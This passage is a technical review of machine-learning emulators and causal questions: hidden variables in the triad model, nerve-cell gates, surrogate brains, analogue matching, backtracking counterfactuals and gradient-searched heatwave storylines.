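Another approach is to use physical equations to calculate what the emulator cannot learn from the data. In *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026), these equations supply the heating or cooling that carbon dioxide causes at each level of the air, and the emulator predicts how the weather responds. An emulator with an architecture that keeps influences more local produced the expected changes in rainfall and evaporation. Clark and colleagues caution that this method leaves out the rapid response of clouds, and that nobody has shown it to work in long simulations in which the sea also responds.

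### When the ocean responds to the air

All the patch experiments treat sea temperature as an outside influence, but in the real climate the atmosphere also changes it. Winds stir up cold water, evaporation cools the surface and clouds shade it. In the eastern Pacific, for instance, warm water reduces low cloud, and clear skies also warm the water. Both effects make warm water and clear skies occur together, so a model trained on observations could overestimate how strongly the water affects the clouds. Giving the model the whole state of the air as input would solve this problem, by the rule about direct causes, but ACE does not represent clouds explicitly.

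Holding the sea at a fixed temperature is still a legitimate way to test how the air responds to that temperature. However, it does not show what would happen if a patch of real ocean became two degrees warmer, because the air would carry the extra heat away and the patch would cool. Keeping the patch warm for ten years would take a constant supply of energy.

To study the joint response, researchers connect the emulator to an ocean model. *ACE2-NEMO* (2026) connects ACE2 to NEMO, a physics-based model of the ocean at all depths, which calculates the sea temperature and sea ice that ACE2 receives. Sea temperature is then part of the system's state, so changing it once changes a starting condition. Carbon dioxide and sunlight remain outside inputs. Clark and colleagues used a simple ocean layer with their emulator, so they could not control sea temperature directly. They tested the emulator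 by abruptly quadrupling carbon dioxide, which was the main way to create a mismatch between carbon dioxide and sea temperature. Over longer periods, even carbon dioxide is no longer exogenous, because oceans and forests take it up at a rate that depends on the climate.

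## Unobserved variables and wrong responses

An atmosphere emulator coupled to an ocean model still leaves out much of the climate. Models of almost any real system are similarly incomplete, because instruments record only part of the system's state. A model trained on that part can match its statistics and forecast it well, yet respond wrongly to a perturbation, because the unrecorded variables still affect the recorded ones.

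Unrecorded variables can introduce memory. The walls of a house store heat, so a room that has been warm for hours cools more slowly than one just heated to the same temperature. A model given only the current air temperature must predict the same future for both rooms. Unrecorded variables can also produce noise whose strength depends on the state. In winter, gusts through a leaky window cool a warm room more than a cold one. Without a record of the wind, these changes look like random noise that grows with the room's temperature.

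### A slow variable and two fast ones

Falasca studied both effects in a system small enough to check completely. The triad model, which the mathematician Andrew Majda and his collaborators introduced, has three variables:

dx₁ = (L₁₁x₁ + L₁₂x₂ + L₁₃x₃ + I x₁x₂) dt

dx₂ = (−L₁₂x₁ − I x₁² − (γ₂/ε) x₂) dt + (σ₂/√ε) dW₂

dx₃ = (−L₁₃x₁ − (γ₃/ε) x₃) dt + (σ₃/√ε) dW₃

Each line gives the change in one variable during a short time dt. L₁₁ is negative and pulls x₁ back towards zero. L₁₂ and L₁₃ couple x₁ to the other two variables, and I sets the strength of the nonlinear coupling. The γ terms damp x₂ and x₃, while dW₂ and dW₃ are independent random kicks that keep them moving. The smaller ε is, the faster x₂ and x₃ vary compared with x₁, so at small ε they behave like weather and x₁ like a slow climate pattern.

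The nonlinear terms exchange energy without creating any. The energy is half the sum of the squared variables, so a term in a variable's equation adds energy at a rate equal to that variable times the term. For the two nonlinear terms, these rates add up to x₁ · I x₁x₂ − x₂ · I x₁² = 0. Large-scale motions of air and water exchange energy in a similar way, which is why climate scientists use the triad as a test case.

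Falasca first set ε to 1, so that all three variables changed at similar speeds, and recorded all of them for ten million steps. With a record this long, a shortage of data could hardly explain a failure. He trained two models, both with random noise of constant strength. One was linear, and the other added a neural network with 30 hidden units to the linear part. He then nudged x₁ in many pairs of runs and measured how both the mean and the variance responded.

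The neural model reproduced the distributions of the three variables and their mean responses, and nearly reproduced the variance response. It also followed the triad's response to a slowly growing push on x₁. The linear model reproduced the mean responses surprisingly well, but its variance did not respond.

That zero follows from the model's linearity. If two runs of a linear model receive the same random kicks and one is nudged at the start, the difference between them is whatever remains of the nudge, which is the same for every pair. All the nudged runs therefore shift by the same amount, and their spread doesn't change. In the triad, the term I x₁x₂ makes the effect of the nudge depend on x₂, so some runs shift further than others.

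### When only the slow variable is recorded

Falasca then set ε to 0.01, which made x₂ and x₃ much faster than x₁, and trained new models on x₁ alone. They had the form

dx = (Lx + n(x)) dt + σ dW

where n is a neural network. In one model σ was a constant, which is known as additive noise. In the other it was a second network, σ(x), so the strength of the noise could depend on the state.

There is a good reason to expect the second form. The triad's first equation multiplies x₂ by L₁₂ + I x₁, so the same fluctuation in x₂ moves x₁ more when x₁ is high. Majda and his collaborators had derived the equation for x₁ alone in the limit of very small ε. In it, the noise that comes from x₂ has the strength

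√ε (σ₂/γ₂) (L₁₂ + I x₁)

With Falasca's parameters, the strength is 0.04 + 0.2x₁. It rises from 0.03 to 0.05 as x₁ increases over most of its range, from about −0.05 to 0.05.

The model with additive noise did not reproduce the distribution of x₁ accurately, and it missed the response of the variance. The model with state-dependent noise reproduced the distribution much better, and its variance responded in roughly the right way. The two models' mean responses were practically the same because Falasca had given them the same deterministic part, Lx + n(x), which largely determines the mean response. The change in spread depends on the noise. A perturbation that raises x₁ also strengthens the noise, which drives the runs apart, and a model with constant σ omits this effect. Checking only the mean would therefore have missed the difference between the models. The spread matters in practice because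 the frequency of extremes, such as heatwaves, depends on both the spread and the mean.

Both mean responses also faded too slowly because of memory. A high value of x₁ usually follows upward pushes from x₂ and x₃, which continue for a few more steps. A model that receives only x₁ attributes the effect of these later pushes to x₁ itself, just as a model of the house without the outdoor temperature attributes the effect of lasting warm weather to the room's own warmth. If we ignore the small nonlinear terms, Falasca's parameters imply that x₁ keeps 98% of a nudge from one step to the next in the triad, while the best one-step prediction from x₁ alone keeps 99.2%. A nudge to the model therefore takes about two and a half times as long to fade.

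To fix this, Falasca averaged x₁ over blocks of ten steps before training. The effect of earlier values of x₂ and x₃ fades within a few steps, whereas x₁ takes about 50 steps to relax, so the averaging removes most of the memory and keeps most of the slow motion. After retraining, the model with state-dependent noise matched the distribution and the peak of the variance response, and only the decay was still slightly off.

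One could instead give a model many past values of x₁. Floris Takens proved that, under certain conditions, a long enough history of one variable can stand in for the unrecorded variables. Falasca objects that the theorem does not extend to systems with random noise and becomes impractical when there are many variables. His own remedy would not have worked for every variable of the triad either, because a model of x₂ alone would lack x₁, which changes far too slowly to be treated as noise.

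### Small models or richer data

Falasca uses these experiments to argue for reduced-order models, which contain a few variables chosen for one question and represent everything else as noise. He built one for the effect of sea temperature on the Earth's radiation, the subject of the patch experiments with ACE2. Its 21 variables are the global radiation balance and 20 large-scale patterns of sea temperature. He trained it on monthly averages from a 600-year run of a physics-based climate model. In the climate model, the air over the tropics adjusts to a change in the sea within about 20 days, so a monthly step contains most of the response.

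When Falasca nudged the patterns one by one, the emulator showed the same contrast between the western and eastern Pacific as ACE2 and the physics-based models. He also gave the emulator the sea temperatures from a climate model run in which carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. After he subtracted the direct effect of carbon dioxide, the climate model's radiation balance fell by 0.043 watts per square metre per year and the emulator's by 0.034.

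The emulator again gave nearly the same mean responses with either type of noise, but its variability differed. The largest pattern of sea temperature corresponds to El Niño, and its standard deviation (in arbitrary units) was 28.3 in the climate model, 29.1 in the emulator with state-dependent noise and 42.3 with additive noise. Falasca does not report how the variance responds, because the answer changed when he retrained the noise network, and the 7,200 months of data were too few to settle it. The emulator has therefore not passed the variance-response test that exposed the faulty model of the triad.

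Others hope that richer training data will make general-purpose emulators respond correctly. Clark and colleagues' runs with random carbon dioxide levels support this, and Falasca acknowledges that an emulator with access to the full state would mainly need a very long record. But the richer data must include more variables or more varied conditions. The triad record was already practically endless, and extending it would not have revealed x₂ and x₃. Adding variables can also reduce forecast skill, as it did in Hassanzadeh and colleagues' Lorenz 96 experiment.

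Getting richer data is realistic mainly when the model emulates a simulator, so the case for small models is stronger for the real climate. Small models are also risky, however, because someone has to choose their variables. Falasca acknowledges that this choice depends on the question and that no general mathematical rule guides it.

### Hidden gates in a nerve cell

A network can treat hidden variables as noise or try to reconstruct them from the history of the recorded ones. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (September 2026) tested whether a network that succeeds at reconstructing them has also learned how they behave.

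Nerve cells signal by letting sodium and potassium ions through channels in their membrane. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described this with the membrane voltage V and three hidden variables, n, m and h, which act like gates and vary between 0 and 1:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

dx/dt = (x_∞(V) − x) / τ_x(V), where x is n, m or h

Here C is the membrane's capacitance and I is the current that an experimenter injects. The next three terms are the sodium, potassium and leakage currents. Each gate x moves towards a value x_∞ that depends on the voltage. The time constant τ_x sets how long this takes, and it is shortest for the gate m.

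Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 trajectories from these equations, either injecting a current and recording the voltage (current clamp) or imposing a voltage and recording the current (voltage clamp). The networks received only the currents and voltages, not the gates. But much of the equations' structure was built into the main network. Its latent variables had to relax towards voltage-dependent values, and its currents had the same general form as in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

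After training, the researchers ran four tests:

1. Prediction: does the network predict the next 20 milliseconds from the last 15?
2. State recovery: can a simple decoder, fitted afterwards, read the gates from the latent state and the voltage?
3. Transfer: does the same decoder work for kinds of stimulation that were not in the training data?
4. Dynamics: do the decoded gates change at the rate that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations require?

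For the fourth test, they translated the motion of the latent state z into motion of the gates by the chain rule. If the decoder is r(z, V), the decoded gates change at the rate

(∂r/∂z) dz/dt + (∂r/∂V) dV/dt

The prediction error dropped sharply as the number of latent variables increased to three, the number of gates, and more slowly after that. With three latent variables, the decoder recovered the gates almost perfectly for familiar kinds of stimulation, with an average R² of 0.995 (1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). For unfamiliar kinds, R² was only 0.38, but it rose to 0.84 with six latent variables.

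The fourth test failed. Under voltage clamp, these were the scores for the fast gate m:

| Network | R² for the value of m | R² for its rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Main network, 3 latent variables | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| Main network, 5 latent variables | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| Main network, 6 latent variables | 0.994 | 0.109 |
| S4D, a general sequence model | 0.993 | 0.406 |
| Latent ODE, a continuous-time model | 0.983 | 0.068 |

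The high scores for the value of m owe much to the imposed voltage, which m follows so quickly that the voltage alone predicts it with an R² of 0.976. The latent state removes most of the remaining error, but in a fast gate even a small error in the value has a large effect on the rate. Under the Hodgkin–Huxley equation, an error e in the value shifts the required rate by −e/τ. An error of 0.01 therefore shifts it by 0.1 per millisecond if τ is 0.1 milliseconds, but by only 0.002 per millisecond if τ is 5 milliseconds. The decoded gate can also depart from the equation even where its value is right. The two errors sometimes cancel and sometimes add up, so networks with almost equal scores for the value can differ greatly in their scores for the rate.

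The test can be passed. When Zang and colleagues disguised the true gates with an invertible transformation and ran the same procedure, R² for the rate was 0.995 for a linear disguise and 0.970 for a nonlinear one. The networks' poorer result applies to each network together with its decoder, so the decoder may be partly at fault, though more flexible decoders did not close the gap. The rates matter most to anyone who wants to use such a network for interventions, because they determine what happens after a gate is pushed away from its usual value.

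In another comparison from the same study, Zang and colleagues trained a method that searches for short latent equations, once with the experimenter's command as an input and once without. Under unfamiliar stimulation, the gates could be decoded about equally well from both versions. Under voltage clamp, however, R² for the rates was 0.63 with the command and −0.12 without it, worse than guessing the average.

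### Adding the wiring diagram

Knowing which parts of a system are connected can make up for some of the information missing from the recordings. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tests this on a simulated zebrafish larva that turns and swims to follow moving stripes. Its brain circuit has 36 units in three layers. Eight units in the early pretectum, a visual area, respond to motion. They drive 24 units in the late pretectum, which combine the signals from both eyes, and these drive four command units that control swimming and turning.

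In the first experiment, the researchers took the circuit's true equations, removed the signals from the eyes and used the equations to forecast the activity. The forecasts were worse than assuming that nothing would change, because the circuit falls silent without input, whereas in the recordings the moving stripes kept it active. If the eyes' signals are missing from the data, choosing the model with the smallest forecast error can therefore mean rejecting the correct one.

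In the remaining experiments, all the networks received the signals from the eyes and a record of when the fish was swimming. A language model wrote and revised the code of up to 500 candidate models, guided by their forecast errors. The best candidate's errors were almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods. But its accuracy fell sharply when the stripes moved in a combination absent from the training data.

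The model's average Jacobian showed that its internal connections were also wrong. In the true circuit, the late pretectum depends on the early pretectum and has no connections among its own units. The model largely missed this dependence and relied on connections within the late pretectum. This shortcut works because the late units' recent activity predicts their next activity well.

Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with a description of the circuit's structure. It included a table of which early units connect to which late units, but not whether each connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. The best model from this search recovered the correct signs and relative strengths, and its connectivity error was more than 30 times smaller than the unconstrained model's. The researchers also switched on single units, or all of them at once, and tracked how the activity died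 away. In this test, the error was more than five times smaller than the unconstrained model's.

Part of the improvement came from the description given to the search. The description ruled out connections within the late pretectum, so their absence from the new model is not a finding. It also specified which units depend on their own past and which visual signal drives each early unit. The signs and strengths of the connections did come from the activity data. They are the more valuable result, because biologists can map which neurons connect much more easily than they can measure the effect of each connection. However, the researchers recorded all 36 units without noise, and they leave the case of missing units to future work.

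### Perturbing a surrogate brain

Recordings of the human brain always miss some units. Neuroscientists want to know the brain's effective connectivity, meaning how activity in one region changes activity in another. The direct way to measure it is to stimulate a region and record the rest, but this usually requires electrodes inside the skull. *Mapping effective connectivity by virtually perturbing a surrogate brain* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proposed stimulating an artificial neural network instead.

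They used scans of 800 resting people by functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. For each person, they trained a small network f to predict the activity of 379 brain regions from the previous three scans, taken 0.72 seconds apart. They then raised the input for region i by half a standard deviation, Δ, and measured the change in the next prediction for every region j:

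EC_ij = average over t of [f_j(x(t) + Δe_i, x(t−1), x(t−2)) − f_j(x(t), x(t−1), x(t−2))]

The vector e_i is 1 for region i and 0 for every other region. A positive EC_ij means that region i excites region j in the network, and a negative EC_ij means that region i inhibits region j. EC_ij is essentially the first step of the response operator, for a nudge of finite size.

The researchers first tried the method on a simulated network of neurons, which they could also perturb directly. The connections they found by perturbing the surrogate and those they found by perturbing the original had a correlation of 0.95. For the human brain, they compared the surrogate brain's map, averaged over the 800 people, with a database of electrical stimulation in 613 patients with epilepsy. The correlation was 0.33, so the map accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the stimulation data. A map that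 shows only how strongly the activity of each pair of regions is correlated did worse, with a correlation of 0.20.

Even a perfect method would not reach a correlation of 1. The stimulation data come from different people, all with epilepsy, and record fast electrical responses instead of slow changes in blood oxygen. Stimulation is also less precise than perturbing a single input. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* points out that the current can directly excite nerve fibres passing the electrode and so activate distant neurons.

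Unrecorded regions are a more serious problem because they can create connections that do not exist. Suppose a region C sends random signals with a variance of 1 to regions A and B. They reach A after one step and B after two, and A adds noise of its own with a variance of 0.25. A and B are not connected. But A's activity announces what is about to arrive at B, so a network trained on A and B alone learns

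B(t+1) = 0.8 A(t)

The factor 0.8 is 1/1.25, the share of A's variance that comes from C. Raising A by one unit in this network raises B by 0.8, but in the brain it would not change B. Adding more past activity from A and B does not help, because each signal from C is new. If C is among the recorded regions, the three-scan input contains the original signal, and the false connection disappears.

For this reason, Luo and colleagues included 19 regions below the cortex in the training, although they analysed mainly the 360 regions of the cortex. This protects against confounding by those 19 regions but not by anything the scans miss, such as groups of neurons too small to see or signals from the body. The simulated test with the correlation of 0.95 could not reveal such errors, because the surrogate was trained on all the simulated neurons. The agreement between the maps from two large groups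 of people (a correlation of 0.86) could not reveal them either, since the same hidden influences probably act in both groups.

*Artificial intelligence as a surrogate brain*, a review, describes possible clinical uses of surrogate brains, including locating the source of epileptic seizures and choosing where to stimulate. In *Predicting Neuromodulation Outcome for Parkinson's Disease with Generative Virtual Brain Model*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a virtual brain to each of 106 patients with Parkinson's disease before treatment. They compared each virtual brain's activity with simulated healthy activity to predict who would benefit. In pairs of one patient who later improved and one who did not, the method ranked the two correctly about 87% of the time for deep brain stimulation through implanted electrodes, and 82% for a non-invasive treatment.

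Such predictions require only that the virtual brain's features differ between the two groups of patients, so they can be useful even if it responds wrongly to stimulation. Du and colleagues describe their model as a source of hypotheses about mechanisms. Choosing a target for an electrode is more demanding. *Toward Optimizing Thalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Cortical Modulation* (2026) applies a surrogate brain to stimulation of the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain, and notes that this requires accurate directed connections for each patient. A false connection like the one between A and B could lead a surgeon to stimulate a region that has no effect on the intended target.

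## Selecting matching trajectories from a library

Researchers can study a change without making it by searching a trajectory library for cases in which the change has already happened. The library is a stored set of trajectories, recorded from a real system or produced by a simulator under many conditions. To study extra heating in a house, for example, a researcher could compare hours when the heater ran high with similar hours when it did not.

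The attraction is realism. A perturbed model can end up in a state that the system would never visit, but every trajectory in a library is one that the system or simulator really produced. If the library comes from an emulator, of course, this guarantees only that the emulator produced it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect trajectories under conditions as varied as possible.
2. Pick out those that satisfy the condition of interest.
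3. For each of them, find one or more trajectories that were similar beforehand but do not satisfy the condition.
4. Compare what happened next in the two groups.

The third step requires choosing which variables have to match, how to measure distance, and how close a match must be. Weather forecasters, who call a matching state an analogue, made these choices long before neural networks. *The prediction of future from the past* (2012) defines an analogue of the present state x_M as an earlier state x_k with |x_k − x_M| ≤ ε, where ε is the tolerance. It also excludes states from just before x_M, which resemble it only because little has changed in the meantime.

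*Predictability of north Pacific blocking events* (2025) applies the method to blocking, in which a high-pressure system stalls and diverts the usual westerly flow. The library consists of historical simulations by a climate model. The search compares maps of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, using the Euclidean distance between them. For each blocked day, it selects the day with the most similar map, excluding days too close in time. The study then tracks how the centres of the two blocks move apart.

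### When selecting is as good as intervening

For an exogenous variable, such as the outdoor temperature of the house, selecting a value is as good as setting it. For any other variable, the two groups also have to match on every confounder. With X standing for all the confounders, the effect of setting the heating w on an outcome Y is

P(Y | do(w)) = Σ_x P(Y | w, X = x) P(X = x)

One compares cases with the same x, and then averages over x according to how often each value occurs in the whole library.

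This requires two assumptions, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states for a treatment Z that a case either receives (Z = 1) or does not (Z = 0). Let Y(1) and Y(0) be the outcomes the case would have with and without the treatment. Ignorability means that, among cases with the same X, Z is independent of Y(1) and Y(0), so no confounder is missing from X. Overlap means that

0 < p(X) < 1

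where p(X) is the probability of treatment given X. Every kind of case must sometimes receive the treatment and sometimes not.

In the heated house, suppose someone again adds a random amount e to the heating at each step, by fiddling with the heater:

w = −0.1 O + e

The outdoor deviation O and the fiddling e are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 0.01, independent of each other and from step to step. The fiddling then varies as much as the thermostat's part of w, so the heater again seems to do nothing if one ignores the weather.

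Among steps with w = 0.2, on average half of the extra heating comes from the thermostat, so the outdoor air averages one degree colder than usual. The room's own earlier deviation averages zero, so the next room temperature averages 0.2 × (−1) + 0.2 = 0, the same as among steps with w = 0. Among only the steps with O = −1, the weather contributes −0.2 whether w is 0.2 or 0. The room then averages 0 with w = 0.2 and −0.2 with w = 0, and this difference of 0.2 degrees for 0.2 units of heating gives the true effect of +1.

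Continuous measurements hardly ever match exactly, so the tolerance matters. In a library of 10,000 steps, about 800 have O within a tenth of a degree of its usual value, and fitting room temperature against heating in those steps gives a slope of 0.99. Widening the tolerance to a full degree raises the number of matching steps to about 6,800 but lowers the slope to 0.55, because steps with a lower O in this wider band still tend to have more heating.

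Without the fiddling, overlap fails completely, because the thermostat allows only one heating level for each outdoor temperature. A program that returns the nearest available step would still find pairs, but the two steps in each pair would differ in outdoor temperature in proportion to their difference in heating. The estimated effect would be −1 however close the match, as in the model that received only T and w.

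Overlap can also be too small to be useful. With the fiddling, when it is three degrees colder than usual outside, only about one step in 740 has less heating than usual, so a small library may contain no such steps.

With many confounders, matching on each one separately soon becomes impossible. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) showed that matching on the single number p(X), called the propensity score, is enough. This removes the bias from all the observed confounders but not from unobserved ones, and no matches exist where p(X) is 0 or 1.

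Recording more variables makes it more plausible that no confounder is missing. But D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that it also makes overlap harder to satisfy, because the more one knows about a case, the better one can predict its treatment. They analysed a stricter condition, in which the probability of treatment, p(X), stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. With many variables, this is possible only if the treated and untreated groups have nearly the same mean on most of them. Days before a heatwave are unlikely to be that similar to ordinary days across thousands of measurements.

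Matching on an additional variable can also distort the estimated effect if the treatment affects that variable. One extra unit of heating at the current step makes the room 0.8 degrees warmer two steps later. If we compare only cases with the same room temperature after one step, this effect disappears, because all of it passes through that temperature.

This is hard to avoid when studying the sea and the air, because they affect each other. *Disentangling North Atlantic ocean-atmosphere coupling using circulation analogues* (2023) matches months with similar atmospheric circulation to split unusual heat exchange at the sea surface into a part associated with the circulation and a residual. It attributes the residual mainly to the ocean, but also to sea temperatures left over from earlier weather. Because the sea can also influence the circulation, the study matches individual months before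 averaging them into seasons.

### Why close matches are rare

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched for weather analogues in 1969 to find out how fast similar states diverge. *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021) recounts that he described each state by the heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 points over the Northern Hemisphere. His library covered five years, with two states a day. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

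According to *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article on a US government climate site, Huug van den Dool calculated in 1994 that it would take about 10^30 years for two flow patterns over the hemisphere to match within observational error. The article adds that any criterion for choosing analogues ignores something relevant, and that small differences in air and water often grow quickly.

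Platzer and colleagues derived how the quality of matches depends on the size of the library. If it contains L independent states, and d is the number of dimensions in which the system varies near the target state, the average distance to the k-th best match is approximately

r_k = (k/L)^(1/d)

Measured in units of roughly the size of the region the system visits, the distance to the tenth-best match among 10,000 states is 0.03 in two dimensions, 0.25 in five and 0.71 in twenty. In twenty dimensions, even the best matches are only a little closer than states picked at random, and halving their distance would take about a million (2^20) times as many states.

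Forecasters therefore reduce the number of dimensions before they search, for example by matching only large-scale patterns, and they now usually take a few tens of analogues instead of one. Averaging several analogues makes the result less sensitive to noise but includes poorer matches. By the formula above, if a library of 10,000 states has one sufficiently close match in eight dimensions, finding ten equally close matches requires reducing the dimensions to six. This reduction creates another problem for causal questions, because any confounder it drops is no longer matched.

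We can also use a group of analogues to estimate the system's local sensitivities directly from the recorded trajectories. Platzer and colleagues cite their earlier finding that a linear regression fitted to the analogues of a state captures the system's local Jacobian. The regression gives sensitivities only in directions in which the analogues differ. In the house without fiddling, the analogues never differ in heating alone, so the regression can't isolate the effect of heating.

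Emulators can produce libraries far larger than the historical record. Whittaker and Di Luca (2025), in *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, describe such "huge ensembles" as computationally demanding and not very effective at sampling the full range of outcomes. If one run in 1,000 produces a certain kind of heatwave, an ensemble of 75 runs has a 7% chance of containing it, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 runs. The library must also contain closely matched runs without the heatwave. Adding runs cannot correct an emulator that responds wrongly, like the versions of ACE2 in which the land cooled when the sea warmed.

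Researchers can instead concentrate computing effort on runs near the event. In ensemble boosting, they restart a simulation from slightly different states shortly before a known extreme. Whittaker and Di Luca report that in 500 such runs of a 2021 heatwave, five-day temperatures reached up to 2.9 degrees above those in the original simulated event. Other algorithms stop some runs partway and copy those heading towards the extreme.

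### Selecting an event also selects its past

Choosing trajectories by an event, such as a warm room or a heatwave, also selects for the conditions that usually lead to it. The selected trajectories show what earlier conditions would have produced the event. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual. It keeps the laws of the system and changes the background conditions, whereas an intervention keeps the background conditions and overrides one of the laws.

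Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, developed a general mathematical account of the idea, with this example:

X := U_X

Y := X + U_Y

Z := X + Y + U_Z

The background variables U_X, U_Y and U_Z are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone observes X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, which implies U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1. What would have happened if Y had been 3?

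An intervention replaces the second equation with Y := 3. X remains 1, and Z becomes 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Backtracking keeps all three equations, so X + U_Y must equal 3. If only U_Y changes, X is still 1 and Z is 3. If only U_X changes, X is 2 and Z is 4. Raising both by half a unit gives X = 1.5 and Z = 3.5.

To choose among these answers, one has to say how readily each background variable may change. Let r be the variance allowed to U_X divided by the variance allowed to U_Y, with both distributions centred on the actual values. Then X averages 1 + r/(1+r) and Z averages 3 + r/(1+r). The following table compares four questions that are easily confused, with r = 1 in the last row:

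| Question | Average X | Average Z |
|---|---|---|
| What do cases with Y = 3 look like? | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| What if someone set Y to 3 in every case? | 0 | 3 |
| What if someone had set Y to 3 in the observed case? | 1 | 3 |
| How might Y have come to be 3 in the observed case? | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Plain selection from a library answers the first question. It is an extreme form of backtracking in which the actual case does not affect which alternatives count as likely, a form that von Kügelgen and colleagues also consider. Preferring library members close to the actual case comes closer to answering the last question. Neither kind of selection gives the effect of setting Y unless one also matches on X.

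Some backtracking questions have no answer. If the equation is Y := X, no background conditions can make Y differ from X. Likewise, in the house without fiddling, no weather produces extra heating on a day of usual temperature, although anyone could turn up the heater by hand.

Backtracking answers also cannot show which variable causes which. Suppose X and Y are always equal. X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or both may copy the same background variable. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that all three systems give the same backtracking answers. In a library of trajectories from any of these systems, X and Y would rise together.

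*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows how backtracking can produce a questionable cause. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone shatters it while Billy's does not hit it. If the closest alternative in which Billy does not throw is one in which neither child throws, the bottle stays whole in that alternative, and Billy's throw counts as a cause. A library in which neither child ever throws without the other would lead to the same conclusion.

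Backtracking is still the right approach for diagnosis, which aims to find out how an event could have come about. In experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, people were more likely to backtrack when asked about an event's causes, and mostly did not when asked about its effects.

### Running one saved state twice

An experimenter with a simulator can create a matching trajectory instead of searching for one. They save the simulator's complete state, run it forward with an action, then restore the state and run it again without the action. In the house, the two runs would have the same weather and fiddling, so any difference between the rooms would come only from the extra heating.

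*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Intervention Modeling* (2020) tested models on such forks. After ten steps, a trajectory split into two futures, one with an intervention and one without, and each continued for ten more steps. The study's model, which keeps a separate latent state for the effects of interventions, followed both futures closely, while competing models often diverged from them.

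In September 2026, Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, made the forks part of the training. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) is a network that predicts the latent state of the next observation instead of the observation itself. Resani and Shi ran each saved state once with an action a and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. They kept later actions and random noise the same. The target was the difference between the two latent futures:

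Δz = z(with a) − z(with the reference action)

The model also runs twice to predict this difference, and training penalizes the squared error of the predicted difference along with the usual prediction error. These pairs of runs come from the simulator that the model has to imitate, so they add evidence about how that simulator responds, whereas Falasca's pairs came from the emulator and could show only the emulator's response.

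The researchers first fine-tuned an existing model on 10,000 pairs from Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. They trained a control model on both runs of every pair as ordinary examples, without comparing them. Training on differences made the error in predicted latent effects 28% smaller than the control's, and the ordinary prediction error 40% smaller. But these errors were measured in each model's own latent space. When the researchers translated the effects into movements of the block, the advantage disappeared on new trials with independently drawn actions. In the trials where the block moved, the error was 3% larger than the control's. Pairs based on natural sequences of expert actions worked better, reducing the error in block movement by 13.5% on other natural sequences.

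In CausalWorld, where a robot finger pushes a block, the researchers also changed the block's mass and friction after training. For pairs in which the block moved, the error in predicted effects was about 20% smaller than the control's, but the error in ordinary forecasts was more than 50% larger. Forecasts got worse when the researchers trained the model with the differences from the start. Fine-tuning a finished model with the differences kept forecasts about as accurate as before and still reduced the error in effects by 13% under the changed physics.

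Resani and Shi also tested whether pairs reveal where an action enters a system. They simulated four objects in a ring, each passing effects to the next, and three irrelevant variables strongly correlated with the action during training. One model had to choose a single variable for the action to enter, and it chose an irrelevant one in every test case. Training it on the differences did not help. When they also trained it on which variable responded first, it chose the right object in 99.95% of cases. The model with the smallest errors in both forecasts and effects did not represent the point of entry.

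Response times identify direct links only if observations are frequent enough. If an effect passes from A to B to C between two observations, the data look the same as if A acted on B and C directly. In a ring of six objects, the score for identifying direct links (1 is perfect) fell from 0.999 to 0.549 when the effect spread by two stages within one observed step.

The method needs a simulator whose complete state can be restored. Two trials with a real robot don't share the exact starting state or the noise, so the difference between them is noisy and may be biased. Resani and Shi say their training captures how interventions spread in the observed runs, and they do not claim to identify the underlying mechanism.

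### Searching for a hotter heatwave

When a library lacks the event of interest, gradients can help to find a starting state that leads to it. Whittaker and Di Luca did this for the heatwave of June 2021 in the Pacific Northwest, when the temperature in Lytton, Canada, reached 49.6 °C. They used NeuralGCM, which is differentiable throughout, and looked for a starting state on 21 June, eight days before the peak, that would make the heatwave even hotter. The search minimized

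L = β T_ref / T_mean + Σ_i λ_i (Δx_i / Δx_ref,i)²

T_mean is the temperature near the ground, averaged over the region and the last five days of an 11-day run. The first term falls as the heatwave becomes hotter, and the second grows with the changes Δx_i to the starting state. T_ref and Δx_ref,i are typical sizes, and β and λ_i set the balance between the two terms. This is a backtracking question because the method searches for a nearby past that leads to the stated event.

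For comparison, the researchers ran a 75-member ensemble with a version of NeuralGCM that adds random perturbations to its learned physics. After 50 search steps, the peak temperature in the region was 37.0 °C, and after 75 it was 38.9 °C, up to 3.7 degrees above the hottest ensemble member. The high-pressure system over the region was stronger, and the large atmospheric waves had higher ridges and deeper troughs, as meteorologists would expect in a severe heatwave. A finer grid gave similar results.

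The ensemble is an imperfect comparison for the search because it perturbed the learned physics but not the starting state, so the search could change things that the ensemble could not, such as the initial surface pressure. The search may well have also taken more computation. Whittaker and Di Luca count its 50 steps against the ensemble's 75 runs as a saving of a third, but every search step also needs a backward pass.

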